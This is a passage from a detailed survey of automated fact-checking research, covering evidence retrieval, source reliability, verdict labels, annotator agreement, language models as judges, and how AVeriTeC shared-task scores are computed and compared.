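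Even when researchers use a saved copy, a language model may have been trained on the fact-check itself. When Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B no evidence, it correctly labelled 42% of the true claims, but only 13% after they replaced names with placeholders. GPT-2-XL, whose training text ended in 2017, showed no such drop, so the newer model had probably memorised how events turned out. *DEFAME* (2024) introduced a collection of claims whose fact-checks appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended, which works only until newer models are trained on those fact-checks too.

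A fact-checker who looks into a claim three weeks after it appeared can legitimately use anything published in the meantime. *RAEGNet* (2026) describes a system that separates earlier evidence from later evidence. It excludes other people's verdicts from both, but accepts later facts for checking a story after the event. A test that uses later evidence can't show how well the system would have done on the day the story appeared.

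### Moving to another subject

Systems that retrieve well on one subject can do badly on another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* used four collections to compare simple methods, language models and the two best entries from a 2025 AVeriTeC contest. The winner, AIC CTU, is an earlier version of Ullrich and Drchal's system. The table shows the runner-up, Sanctuary. Its verdicts scored higher than the winner's on all four collections by macro F1, but on only two by accuracy.

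| Collection | Claims and evidence | Evidence found by word matching | Evidence found by Sanctuary | Sanctuary's verdicts (macro F1) | Verdicts without evidence (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Real claims, web pages | 13% | 8% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| SciFact | Experts' claims, biomedical abstracts | 22% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts, scientific abstracts | 8% | 12% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
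| ClimateFEVER | Real climate claims, Wikipedia | 14% | 19% | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The evidence columns show how much of the annotators' evidence was in the first five results. The last column is for a simple program that was trained on other claims in the same collection and given only the claim's words.

Sanctuary found most of the evidence for SciFact, where experts had written the claims in scientific language. It found little for ClimateCheck, where the posts contained slang and hashtags and there were 394,269 abstracts to search. Its verdicts on ClimateCheck were worse than those of a program that read no evidence, though that program had been trained on similar posts. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because Sanctuary's scores for each label on ClimateCheck imply a macro F1 of 0.51, not the reported 0.31. The higher figure is still below the other program's 0.59, but it makes the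 drop from SciFact only half as large.

Simple word matching beat both contest systems on AVeriTeC, where claims and web pages use similar language. Testing on AVeriTeC alone might therefore lead a developer to drop the search by meaning, while testing only on SciFact would make word matching look obsolete.

The study also replaced the retrieved evidence with gold evidence, meaning evidence that human annotators had recorded as correct. This raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and collection. A similar test of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, used small samples of 63 and 55 claims.

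| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Accuracy on AVeriTeC | Accuracy on ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| The claim and retrieved evidence | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The claim and gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

A strong model performed much worse with poor evidence than with no evidence. This may not mean that the evidence misled it, because a model that receives three irrelevant passages and has to judge whether they settle the claim can reasonably answer "not enough information", which counts as wrong if the claim is false. The model may also have scored highly without evidence partly from memory, since the AVeriTeC claims date from 2021 or earlier. The evidence came from a single keyword search of a fixed collection, so a current system with live web search should do better than 38%.

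### Judging the source

A page can be relevant and still be false. Among the 100 MultiFC claims that Glockner and colleagues read, 40 had search results that supported the false claim. In 35 of these cases the supporting page was misinformation, and in the other five the claim had later become true.

Many systems ignore this. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, note that developers often treat a high position in the search results as a sign of credibility, although false pages can rank highly. Systems that do assess sources use several methods:

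- **Published ratings.** The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* looks up each publisher on Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website where volunteers rate news outlets.
- **Scores for the text.** In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a language model rates each document's credibility from 0 to 10.
- **Adjusted rankings.** *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) moves pages up or down according to reliability ratings that its developers set by hand. For some queries this made the results worse.
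- **Background checks.** A language model researches an outlet's owners, funding and record of errors, and writes a short profile.

Ratings are easy to use but don't cover every page, and a good newspaper can still get a story wrong. Scoring the text works for any page, but a well-written falsehood may score highly. *Attacks by Content* (2025) similarly criticises earlier programs for judging outlets by the surface form of their writing, and favours gathering outside evidence about the source. Background checks gather such evidence, but models are not yet good at writing them. Nichols and colleagues collected 21,921 documents about 200 outlets and compared models' profiles of the outlets with those written by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check. The best model reproduced 30% of the facts. GPT-5-mini reproduced 25% from memory and 28% with the documents, though it made fewer errors than the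 other models. The measure doesn't count true facts that the volunteers left out, so it may understate the quality of the models' profiles.

An accurate rating of a source's trustworthiness is useful only if the system applies it sensibly. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave models evidence with each source labelled as high or low trust, then swapped the labels without changing the text. One claim was that ICE, the American immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's website. The model supported the claim when the source was labelled high trust, but answered that there was not enough information when it was labelled low trust.

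The swap changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts from versions of Qwen3, and up to 50% from a model trained for fact-checking. Su and colleagues think a label should affect a model's confidence but not its verdict. This is debatable, because declining to rely on an untrustworthy source seems reasonable. A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is harder to defend when the text hasn't changed. Such reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts in their main test. Weighing sources that contradict each other is part of reaching a verdict.

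Language models make these problems worse because anyone can now use them to produce many fluent articles that repeat a false claim. A system that counts agreeing pages could mistake these articles for independent confirmation, and scoring pages on writing quality would not help. None of these tests measured how often this happens. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that invented and incorrect citations are becoming rarer as models improve, but that even a system that cites perfectly depends on the quality of its sources. A system can avoid bad pages by searching only an approved list, but it will then find nothing about many claims.

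### Evidence that a program can't reach

Software can't read some of the evidence that exists. Renée DiResta built a bot that drafts corrections for Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. In DiResta (2026), *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. An election official may also answer a rumour on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but her bot can't, though X would let it read posts if she paid for access. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere.

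Better models don't solve the problem of sites that block bots or charge for access. The site's owner still has to let the bot in, or someone has to pay. Better models also can't retrieve evidence that has never been online, such as the answers fact-checkers get by phoning a press office. An AI agent could email the press office instead, but it would still have to wait for a reply.

Models have improved most at matching different vocabulary, translating, and following a claim through several searches. They can also judge many claims from memory. On Yang's test of 95 claims about subjects such as science and history, GPT-5.4 was right on 96.8% from memory and 97.9% with web search, a difference of one claim. Search matters more for new claims, which have the least published evidence. Lu and Setiawan point out that if false claims usually spread before anyone publishes good evidence against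 them, there is a limit to what any system can do on the first day. Nobody has measured that limit. The share of AVeriTeC claims without datable earlier evidence, 54%, is not a reliable estimate of it because it includes claims whose evidence had no date.

DiResta's bot handles questions about when polling places close fairly easily, because official websites list the times. But when a new video seems to show a ballot worker doing something suspicious, someone who knows what happened has to explain it, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election. During the 2020 election, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, was in touch with local officials and quickly answered such rumours on a website that anyone writing a correction could cite.

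## Reaching and explaining a verdict

Once a system has gathered evidence, it has to choose a label for the claim. In the older method, a program compares each passage with the claim and decides whether the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. This comparison is a modern form of the textual entailment that Vlachos and Riedel had in mind. A rule, such as a majority vote, then combines the results. In the newer method, a language model receives the claim and all the passages together and is asked for a verdict with reasons.

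The older method is easier to trace because each passage has its own result, but it works poorly when no single passage settles the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that 50% of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, when the evidence shows 33% on 31 January. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but a person would reject the claim because the rate is very unlikely to rise that much in a day. AVeriTeC's annotators could include this kind of reasoning in their written justifications.

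Programs that compare passages with claims can also reach different verdicts even when their accuracy is similar. *Verify with Caution* (2025) tested several on whether a source supports a statement. GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller model, Bespoke-7B, scored 76.2% and 77.4% on balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported statements). But on five of 14 collections, they agreed on fewer than half of the statements that at least one of them had flagged as unsupported. A developer who swapped one for the other could therefore change many verdicts with little change in overall accuracy.

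### What different labels leave out

The New York children's agency's claim that adoptions were rising was technically true, but the periods it chose hid a slowdown. The table shows the verdict the claim would probably receive under four common sets of labels.

| Labels | Likely verdict | What the verdict leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| True, false | True | The slowdown |
| Five grades from true to false | Half true | Whether the figures are wrong or only selective |
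| Supported, refuted, not enough evidence | Supported | The slowdown, since the third label covers only missing evidence |
| AVeriTeC's four labels | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Whether the sources disagree or the claim is selective |

The five grades come from Vlachos and Riedel. According to Truong and Tian's *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the three-way scheme became standard after FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims built from Wikipedia. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added the fourth label for claims on which sources legitimately disagree and for true claims that mislead by leaving out context. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which of the two applies.

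*VeriTaS* (2026) separates them by asking up to four questions in order: whether any pictures or video are authentic, whether the claim presents them in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. The adoption claim would pass the third question and fail the fourth. However, the assessment stops if a claim presents its pictures or video in the wrong context or is false, so a false claim gets no separate score for what it omits.

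Some fact-checkers, including Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica, write the verdict as one or more sentences rather than a label. This lets them specify which part of a claim is wrong. One Polish editor told Warren and colleagues that he would rather readers remembered a sentence than a label, but he also worried that loaded verbs could manipulate them. Single-word labels are quicker to understand, but Poynter (2017) warned that they can become the only thing readers notice, and that editors' standards may drift over the years.

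Researchers who combine data from several organisations have to translate all these verdicts into one scheme. The sample that Truong and Tian examined had 23 different labels, which the dataset reduces to false, true and "mixture". This removes much of the detail in the fact-checkers' ratings before a system processes them.

The rarest labels are the hardest to score well on. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62.0% of claims are refuted, 25.5% are supported, 6.3% have conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and 6.2% lack enough evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would be 62% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.19 because it would score zero on the other three labels.

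### How often people agree

Two people who label claims will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators repeat the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 AVeriTeC claims, and reported agreement on the verdicts using two versions of kappa. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The free-marginal version assumes that someone guessing would use the four labels equally often, so chance agreement is 25%. It was 0.619, which means the annotators agreed on about 71% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often people actually used each label. Because most claims were refuted, chance agreement rises to about 43%, and kappa falls to 0.503 for the same verdicts.

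Some of the disagreement probably arose because each annotator searched for evidence separately. In *Ev2R*, people judged evidence that systems had already retrieved, and their agreement on the verdict was 0.732 (Krippendorff's alpha). The comparison is rough because the claims and annotators were different.

Experts can agree on the facts and still disagree on the verdict. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts judge claims in AI-written news, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.39. Most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly regard the structure of the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could know the same governments' positions and still disagree on whether those governments amounted to "most states".

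### Why studies of fact-checkers disagree

Several researchers have compared organisations that checked the same claim. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compares PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, and *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compares PolitiFact with Snopes. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Lelo of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election.

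| Study | Claims in common | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lelo | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | 521 (70%) |

The two studies found similar percentages but drew different conclusions. An early draft of Lim's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52 and "little agreement". Lee and colleagues reported high agreement, with only one real contradiction in 749 claims.

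They reached that figure by reading the 228 pairs with different ratings and looking for an explanation:

- In 98 pairs, Snopes had used a label that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire".
- In 59, the two had focused on different things. Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21%, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" over "false" because their office budgets had gone up.
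- In 57, the claims were not quite the same.
- In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false. For one of these, PolitiFact published three days later.

The remaining pair concerned Ben Carson's statement that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to include all Americans.

The 57 mismatched pairs clearly shouldn't count as disagreements, and without them the share of identical ratings rises to about 75%. Whether the 59 differences in focus should count is more debatable. The two organisations agreed about congressional pay but gave readers different verdicts, and a system trained on both would have to learn two answers. Lee and colleagues measured whether fact-checkers contradict each other on the facts, while Lim's draft measured whether they choose the same rating.

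*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and the *Washington Post*'s ratings of statements Donald Trump made as president. The two nearly always agreed that a statement was false or misleading, but the correlation between their ratings of how false it was was only 0.451, where 1 would be a perfect match. Statements that PolitiFact called half true received an almost random spread of ratings from the *Post*. For example, the *Post* gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection its worst rating, four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land after not building a golf course there.

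The agreement on truth and falsehood may be overstated, because the *Post*'s database listed only false and misleading statements. It couldn't include a statement that PolitiFact called false and the *Post* called true. The results of such studies also depend on which claims they compare. Lee and colleagues describe one study that found consistent verdicts on political advertisements, and another in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt.

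Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claim, so most verdicts can't be compared with a second one. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 checked claims from 39 organisations and found 2,977 distinct claims that more than one had examined. When verdicts differ, researchers usually take a majority vote, which assumes that every organisation is equally reliable and thorough.

### Language models as judges

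Given the gold evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 matched AVeriTeC's verdicts 87.3% of the time on a small sample, while the annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time. The annotators' task was harder because they had to find the evidence themselves.

The performance of older models varied widely between languages and types of claim. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages and tested five models, including GPT-4o. All five models misjudged claims phrased as facts more often than claims phrased as opinions. This may be surprising, because factual wording makes a claim look easier to check.

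*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models from 2024 on professional fact-checks, with the sentences that revealed the verdict removed. The table shows how often each model reached the right verdict.

| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
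| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

The sets of claims weren't equivalent, so the gaps between languages are hard to interpret. The effect of translation is better evidence that language itself was a problem, because the claims stayed the same. The scoring was also crude because Shah counted only "refuted" as correct, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored perfectly.

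Shah then tested Llama on damaged evidence. When a program deleted 40% of the sentences most relevant to the claim, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 56%. Changing details in those sentences did more harm than deleting them, lowering accuracy to 22%, and to 17% with more changes. But the model was instructed to judge from the documents, and once somebody has altered the passage that refutes a claim, "refuted" may no longer be the right verdict based on those documents. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of trusting a single document than of poor reasoning.

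Human labels can also make a model look worse than it is. In *NewsBench*, AI judges had a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' labels. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had labelled false and the experts had labelled true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

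Using a second model as the reference has the opposite problem: two models can share a mistake, and their agreement would then make both look accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared verdicts from Grok, the chatbot on X, with those of Perplexity, another AI system. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. An earlier study of different posts, which the paper cites, found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 57.9% of the time, though that study also allowed an "uncertain" verdict, which leaves more room for disagreement.

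### When sources conflict

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe a system that weighs conflicting evidence instead of counting the pages on each side:

1. A language model decides whether each item supports or refutes the claim, or is irrelevant.
2. It scores the item from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, how well its names, dates, places and numbers match, how reliable the source is, and how much factual content it has. The average is the item's quality score.
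3. The system adds up the quality scores on each side. The higher total wins, and a tie counts as "refuted".
4. It discards weak items and asks the model whether the rest establish the claim. A "supported" verdict has to pass another check, which rejects evidence that only quotes a rumour.

Suppose three posts repeat a rumour and have quality scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, while a correction from a scientific journal scores 0.9. An unweighted vote would favour the rumour by three to one, but weighting by quality favours the correction by 0.9 to 0.8. One more post repeating the rumour with a score of 0.3 would reverse the result. Weighting makes it harder for a claim to win by repetition but doesn't prevent it, so the checks in the last step matter.

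Evidence can also support one part of a claim and refute another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a post saying that a study links Covid vaccines to a rise in deaths. The evidence may confirm that deaths rose but refute the suggestion that vaccines caused the rise. Counting the two parts equally would make the post half true, although its main point is false.

To test CoVer, Zhang and colleagues collected 33,686 posts on X whose Community Notes disagreed. Using GPT-4o, CoVer gave the right verdict for 86.0% of them, and its closest rival, Confact, for 82.8%. But the right verdict was "refuted" for 81.5% of the posts, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been almost as accurate as either. On balanced accuracy, which gives the two verdicts equal weight, Confact scored 76.1% and CoVer 64.5%. These figures imply that CoVer recognised about 99% of the posts it should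 have refuted but only 30% of those it should have supported, while Confact recognised about 66% of the latter.

CoVer's design explains at least some of this caution. If the evidence is insufficient, the system answers "refuted", because its main version has no label for uncertainty. Treating an unproven claim as false may suit a platform whose main aim is to catch misinformation, but a fact-checker would have to correct the verdict. The labels are also imperfect, since they come from users' ratings of the notes, and a third of the conflicts were about whether a post needed a note at all.

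### Declining to answer

Fact-checkers sometimes publish "not enough evidence" as a verdict on a claim. One fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that this verdict can show readers that a popular belief has no good data behind it. A system that abstains gives no verdict and leaves the claim for someone else to judge.

Evaluating a system that can abstain requires both its coverage, which is the share of claims it answers, and its selective accuracy, which is the share of those answers that are right. In Saju and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 73.3%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims, so it gave a correct verdict for only about 42% of all the claims.

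Yang's agent, which used GPT-5.4, abstained far less. It answered 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right, a selective accuracy of 97.8%. Five of the six claims it declined to answer rested on ordinary web pages, news or forums, so it may have abstained because the sources were weak. But the same model with a simple web search answered all 95 claims and got 93 right. Both systems made two mistakes, so abstaining prevented no errors overall and left six claims for a person to check. Abstaining might be more useful on harder claims, where a system that always answers would make more mistakes.

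### What a justification has to show

Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted a justification that would let someone else repeat the check. The justification should therefore list the sources and search terms, say why the checker chose each source, and cite the exact passage or page. For a false claim, fact-checkers explain what is true and where the mistake came from. A misleading claim usually needs a longer explanation, because fact-checkers have to show what is missing. If the system gives an uncertain verdict, it should also give a reason, for example that the only available data come from a scientist who has often had to retract papers.

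One Polish fact-checker tested his articles by checking whether the arguments listed in the summary led to the verdict. If they didn't, his team kept working. This tests whether the arguments are good enough to support the verdict, but not whether the team used them to reach it. Fact-checkers often struggle to explain how they reached a verdict.

The reasons a language model gives for a decision can also differ from what led to it, and models are harder to question about this. A model can choose a label because of a familiar phrase and then write a sensible argument for that label. CoVer's totals are easier to inspect because anyone can repeat the addition, but a language model still produces the scores.

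Grading the explanation doesn't solve this. Shah had two stronger models score each explanation for logic, use of evidence and three kinds of bias. As the evidence got worse, these scores fell more slowly than accuracy did. The bias scores barely changed, so an explanation could lose most of its marks for logic and still get a fairly high total score.

### Writing the whole article

In one 2026 CheckThat! task, systems wrote a full article with citations. They were given the claim, source documents and the professional fact-checker's verdict, so the task tested how well they could argue for a known verdict. The score averaged four measures: how well the article supported the professional's text, how accurate its citations were, how complete they were, and how many of the sources it covered.

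| | Official baseline (GPT-5-mini) | Truong and Tian (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the professional's text | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Accuracy of citations | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Completeness of citations | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Coverage of sources | 0.329 | 0.902 |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.428 |

Truong and Tian came third out of nine teams, almost entirely because of coverage. Their program helped the model use more of the documents, but it also added citations automatically. If the article mentioned a source without citing it properly, the program put a citation at the end. It also added a sentence listing empty or unusable documents as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". Truong and Tian acknowledge that they designed these additions to raise the score. The additions don't help a reader repeat the check, and the sentence about consulting the documents could mislead.

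Telling the model the verdict improved its citations but barely helped it reproduce the professional's reasoning. In a development test with 200 claims, citation accuracy rose from 0.051 to 0.210, while agreement with the professional's text rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. Larger models and more elaborate systems may do better. QRAFT, an earlier system built on GPT-4o, used separate agents to plan, write and edit each article. It beat simpler methods on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers still preferred human-written articles.

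## Which step causes the errors in a complete system

In a complete system, a mistake in one step reaches every step after it. If four steps each handle 90% of claims correctly and their mistakes are independent, the share of claims that come through all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. Making one of the steps perfect would raise this only to 73%.

In practice, errors at different steps aren't independent. A vague claim is hard to question, search for and judge, so the same claims tend to fail at several steps. If each step handles 90% of claims correctly, the share that passes all four without error can range from 60%, when no two steps fail on the same claim, to 90%, when all four fail on the same claims. The steps also affect each other. Poor evidence makes a verdict harder to reach, though a system that can search again may recover from a bad first search. A language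 model may also give the right verdict from memory after finding the wrong evidence.

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to trace errors through a system. In a replacement experiment, they swap one step's output for gold data and measure how much the final result improves, which is the most that a better version of the step could improve it. In a removal experiment, they take a step out, or merge it with another, and measure how much the final result worsens. This shows how much the step currently contributes.

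### FEVER: losing the evidence early

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, ran both kinds of experiment on an early system. FEVER is a collection of 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often changing a detail to make the claim false. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The system had three steps:

1. Find the five Wikipedia pages whose words best match the claim.
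2. Pick the five best-matching sentences from those pages.
3. Compare the sentences with the claim and choose a label.

A label of "supported" or "refuted" counted as correct only if the system had also found a complete set of the annotators' evidence. The table shows how many claims still had complete evidence after each search step, and the accuracy a perfect final step could then have reached.

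| After this step | Claims with complete evidence | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding five pages | 55.3% | 70.2% |
| Picking five sentences | 44.2% | 62.8% |

The middle column leaves out claims labelled as lacking information, which need no evidence. When Thorne and colleagues gave the final step gold evidence sentences, it chose the right label for 80.8% of claims. They concluded that selecting the evidence sentences was the hardest part of the task, but their figures support this only if selection includes finding the pages. The page search lost the evidence for 45% of claims, and picking sentences lost it for another 11%.

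The whole system scored 32.6%. If the search and labelling steps had made independent errors, it would have scored about 51% (62.8% × 80.8%). At least part of the gap arose because the labelling step scored 80.8% when given only gold sentences. In the full system it received mostly irrelevant ones, so a poor search also made the labelling worse.

Testing a step by itself could even lead a developer to choose the wrong version. Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the final step what insufficient evidence looks like, using either random Wikipedia sentences or sentences from related pages. The version trained on random sentences reached 88.0% accuracy with gold evidence, but only 23.5% in the full system. The version trained on related pages was less accurate with gold evidence but reached 32.6% in the full system.

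Sentence selection looked much more useful in the removal experiment. When it was removed, the final step had to process whole pages, and the share of correct labels fell from 52.1% to 41.6%, counting labels as correct even if the evidence was wrong. Sentence selection discarded evidence that the system needed, but it discarded even more text that would have caused errors in the final step.

Thorne and colleagues also read 961 of the system's wrong answers. In 58% the system had found no correct evidence, and in 14% it had found suitable evidence but chosen the wrong label. In most of the rest the label was right but the evidence didn't meet the requirements. However, in 22% of the 961 the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed, so some of these errors were gaps in the gold data.

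### How the AVeriTeC score works

AVeriTeC kept FEVER's principle that a verdict counts only if the evidence is good enough. But its evidence comes from the open web, where many pages can settle the same claim, so a system can't be expected to find exactly the pages the annotators used. The score therefore requires only that the system's evidence pass a threshold of similarity to the annotators' evidence. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe how they applied this threshold in a contest.

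They compared each of the system's questions, together with its answer, with the annotators' questions and answers. As in the scoring of questions alone, an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total METEOR score:

evidence score = highest total METEOR score of the pairs / number of reference question-answer pairs

AVeriTeC score = claims with an evidence score of at least 0.25 and the right verdict / all claims

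Suppose the annotators wrote three question-answer pairs about a claim and a system submits two, with these similarities:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's pair A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| System's pair B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The best total comes from matching A with reference 2 and B with reference 1, which gives 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. The more obvious choice, matching A with reference 1, would leave B with at most 0.10. The third reference is unmatched and adds nothing. The evidence score is 0.85 / 3, or 0.28, so the claim counts as correct if the verdict is right. If the annotators had written a fourth pair that matched neither A nor B, the evidence score would be 0.21, and the same answer would count as wrong.

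A low AVeriTeC score can therefore mean wrong verdicts, missing evidence or good evidence worded differently from the reference evidence. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024) report in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* that their system reached the right verdict for 72% of the development claims but had an AVeriTeC score of only 42%. The 30-point gap looks like a problem with finding evidence.

Much of it may be a problem with the automatic scoring. When people rated a sample of the evidence from the contest, their ratings had almost no relation to the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.005 for how much of the reference evidence a system had covered. In one case, evidence with figures that contradicted the reference scored highly because the wording was similar.

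The score also leaves out extracting statements, the first of Vlachos and Riedel's four steps. An annotator has already picked out each claim and rewritten it clearly, so the score doesn't include errors from choosing the wrong statement or misreading a messy post.

### Three contests with three sets of rules

The organisers held contests on text claims in 2024 and 2025, and on claims with images in 2026.

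| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | About 2,200 | 1,000 | 352, with images |
| Models | Any | Open models only | Any |
| Computing limit | None | One graphics processor, one minute per claim on average | None |
| Evidence measure | Similar wording | Share of reference facts covered | Share of reference evidence covered, including images |
| Evidence threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
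| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |
| Best score | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |

In the 2024 AVeriTeC shared task, 18 of the 21 entries beat the baseline. The winner, InFact, used GPT-4o to write questions, answer them and choose verdicts. Most of the leading entries depended on commercial models, which small fact-checking organisations may not be able to afford. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give this cost as one reason for limiting models and computing in 2025. They also replaced METEOR with Ev2R's comparison of individual facts, which counted only how many reference facts a system's evidence supported.

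The fall from 63% to 33% doesn't mean that systems got worse, because the scoring rules changed. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reprints the organisers' scores for the same 2025 entries under both sets of rules.

| System | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
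| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The baseline had the highest score under the 2024 rules and one of the lowest under the 2025 rules. The best 2025 score would have been 50% under the 2024 rules, so the rule change probably explains more than half of the apparent fall in scores. Smaller models and newer claims could explain the rest.

Mistakes in the materials also affected the 2024 results. For each claim, the organisers supplied a "knowledge store" of about 955 web documents so that teams didn't have to pay for searches. Because of a date-format error, some stores for the newer claims contained pages published after the claim, including fact-checks. The average score was 0.30 on the newer claims, which made up half the test, and 0.27 on the rest, though the ranking of the teams hardly changed.

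The new measure agrees better with people, but not closely. Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings of coverage. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 0.31 for their version, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. The measure worked especially badly for the winning team, HUMANE, whose evidence was all text. The reference evidence sometimes included the claim's own image, which the raters often thought unnecessary.

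Some weaknesses appeared in all three contests. The 2024 winner scored 0.73 on refuted claims but only 0.12 on claims that lacked enough evidence and 0.19 on those with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. In 2025 no system scored above 0.10 on either of these rarer labels. Some teams had stopped predicting them, which lowers their scores little when about two-thirds of claims are refuted. Systems in 2025 also averaged only 0.16 on claims involving numbers, compared with 0.30 on claims about events and properties.

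### Pages that nobody could read

Some errors came from the software that downloads web pages and extracts their text, which isn't one of the four steps. In 2024 Malon's team found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, this software had failed to extract at least one of the annotators' documents correctly. In 2025 the average claim had 1,019 web addresses in its store, but only 593 had usable text. Login pages, cookie notices and PDF files were among the causes of such problems across the contests.

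In 2026 HUMANE downloaded the pages again with a program that operates a web browser, and obtained 24.4% more text about the claims' wording and 15.7% more about their images. An experiment that supplies gold evidence would count an unreadable page as a search error, even though a better search wouldn't have made the page readable.

Systems also introduced errors when they turned documents into answers. For each of the top four entries in 2024, Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 answers that a program couldn't confirm were supported by their sources. InFact had copied all of its answers from the sources. The sources supported 19 of HUMANE's answers, 17 of AIC CTU's and 12 of Dunamu-ml's. The mistakes typically arose when the systems wrote the answers, for instance by taking a passage out of context.

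### One request or several steps?

As language models improved, some developers questioned whether they still needed separate steps. The best-known example of a simple design is AIC CTU, from the Czech Technical University in Prague. It uses the claim itself as the search query and selects ten varied passages. It then sends them to a language model in a single request for up to ten questions with answers, a rating of each possible verdict from 1 to 5, and a final verdict. The questions help explain the verdict, but they can't guide the search because the system writes them afterward.

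Ullrich and colleagues tried adding a separate program for verdicts, but it lowered the AVeriTeC score on the development claims from 0.42 to 0.36. They also tried combining its verdicts with GPT-4o's, but no combination was more accurate than GPT-4o alone, so they left the program out. Improving the request to GPT-4o worked better. Removing the worked examples, answer types and ratings from the request lowered the test score from 0.50 to 0.47.

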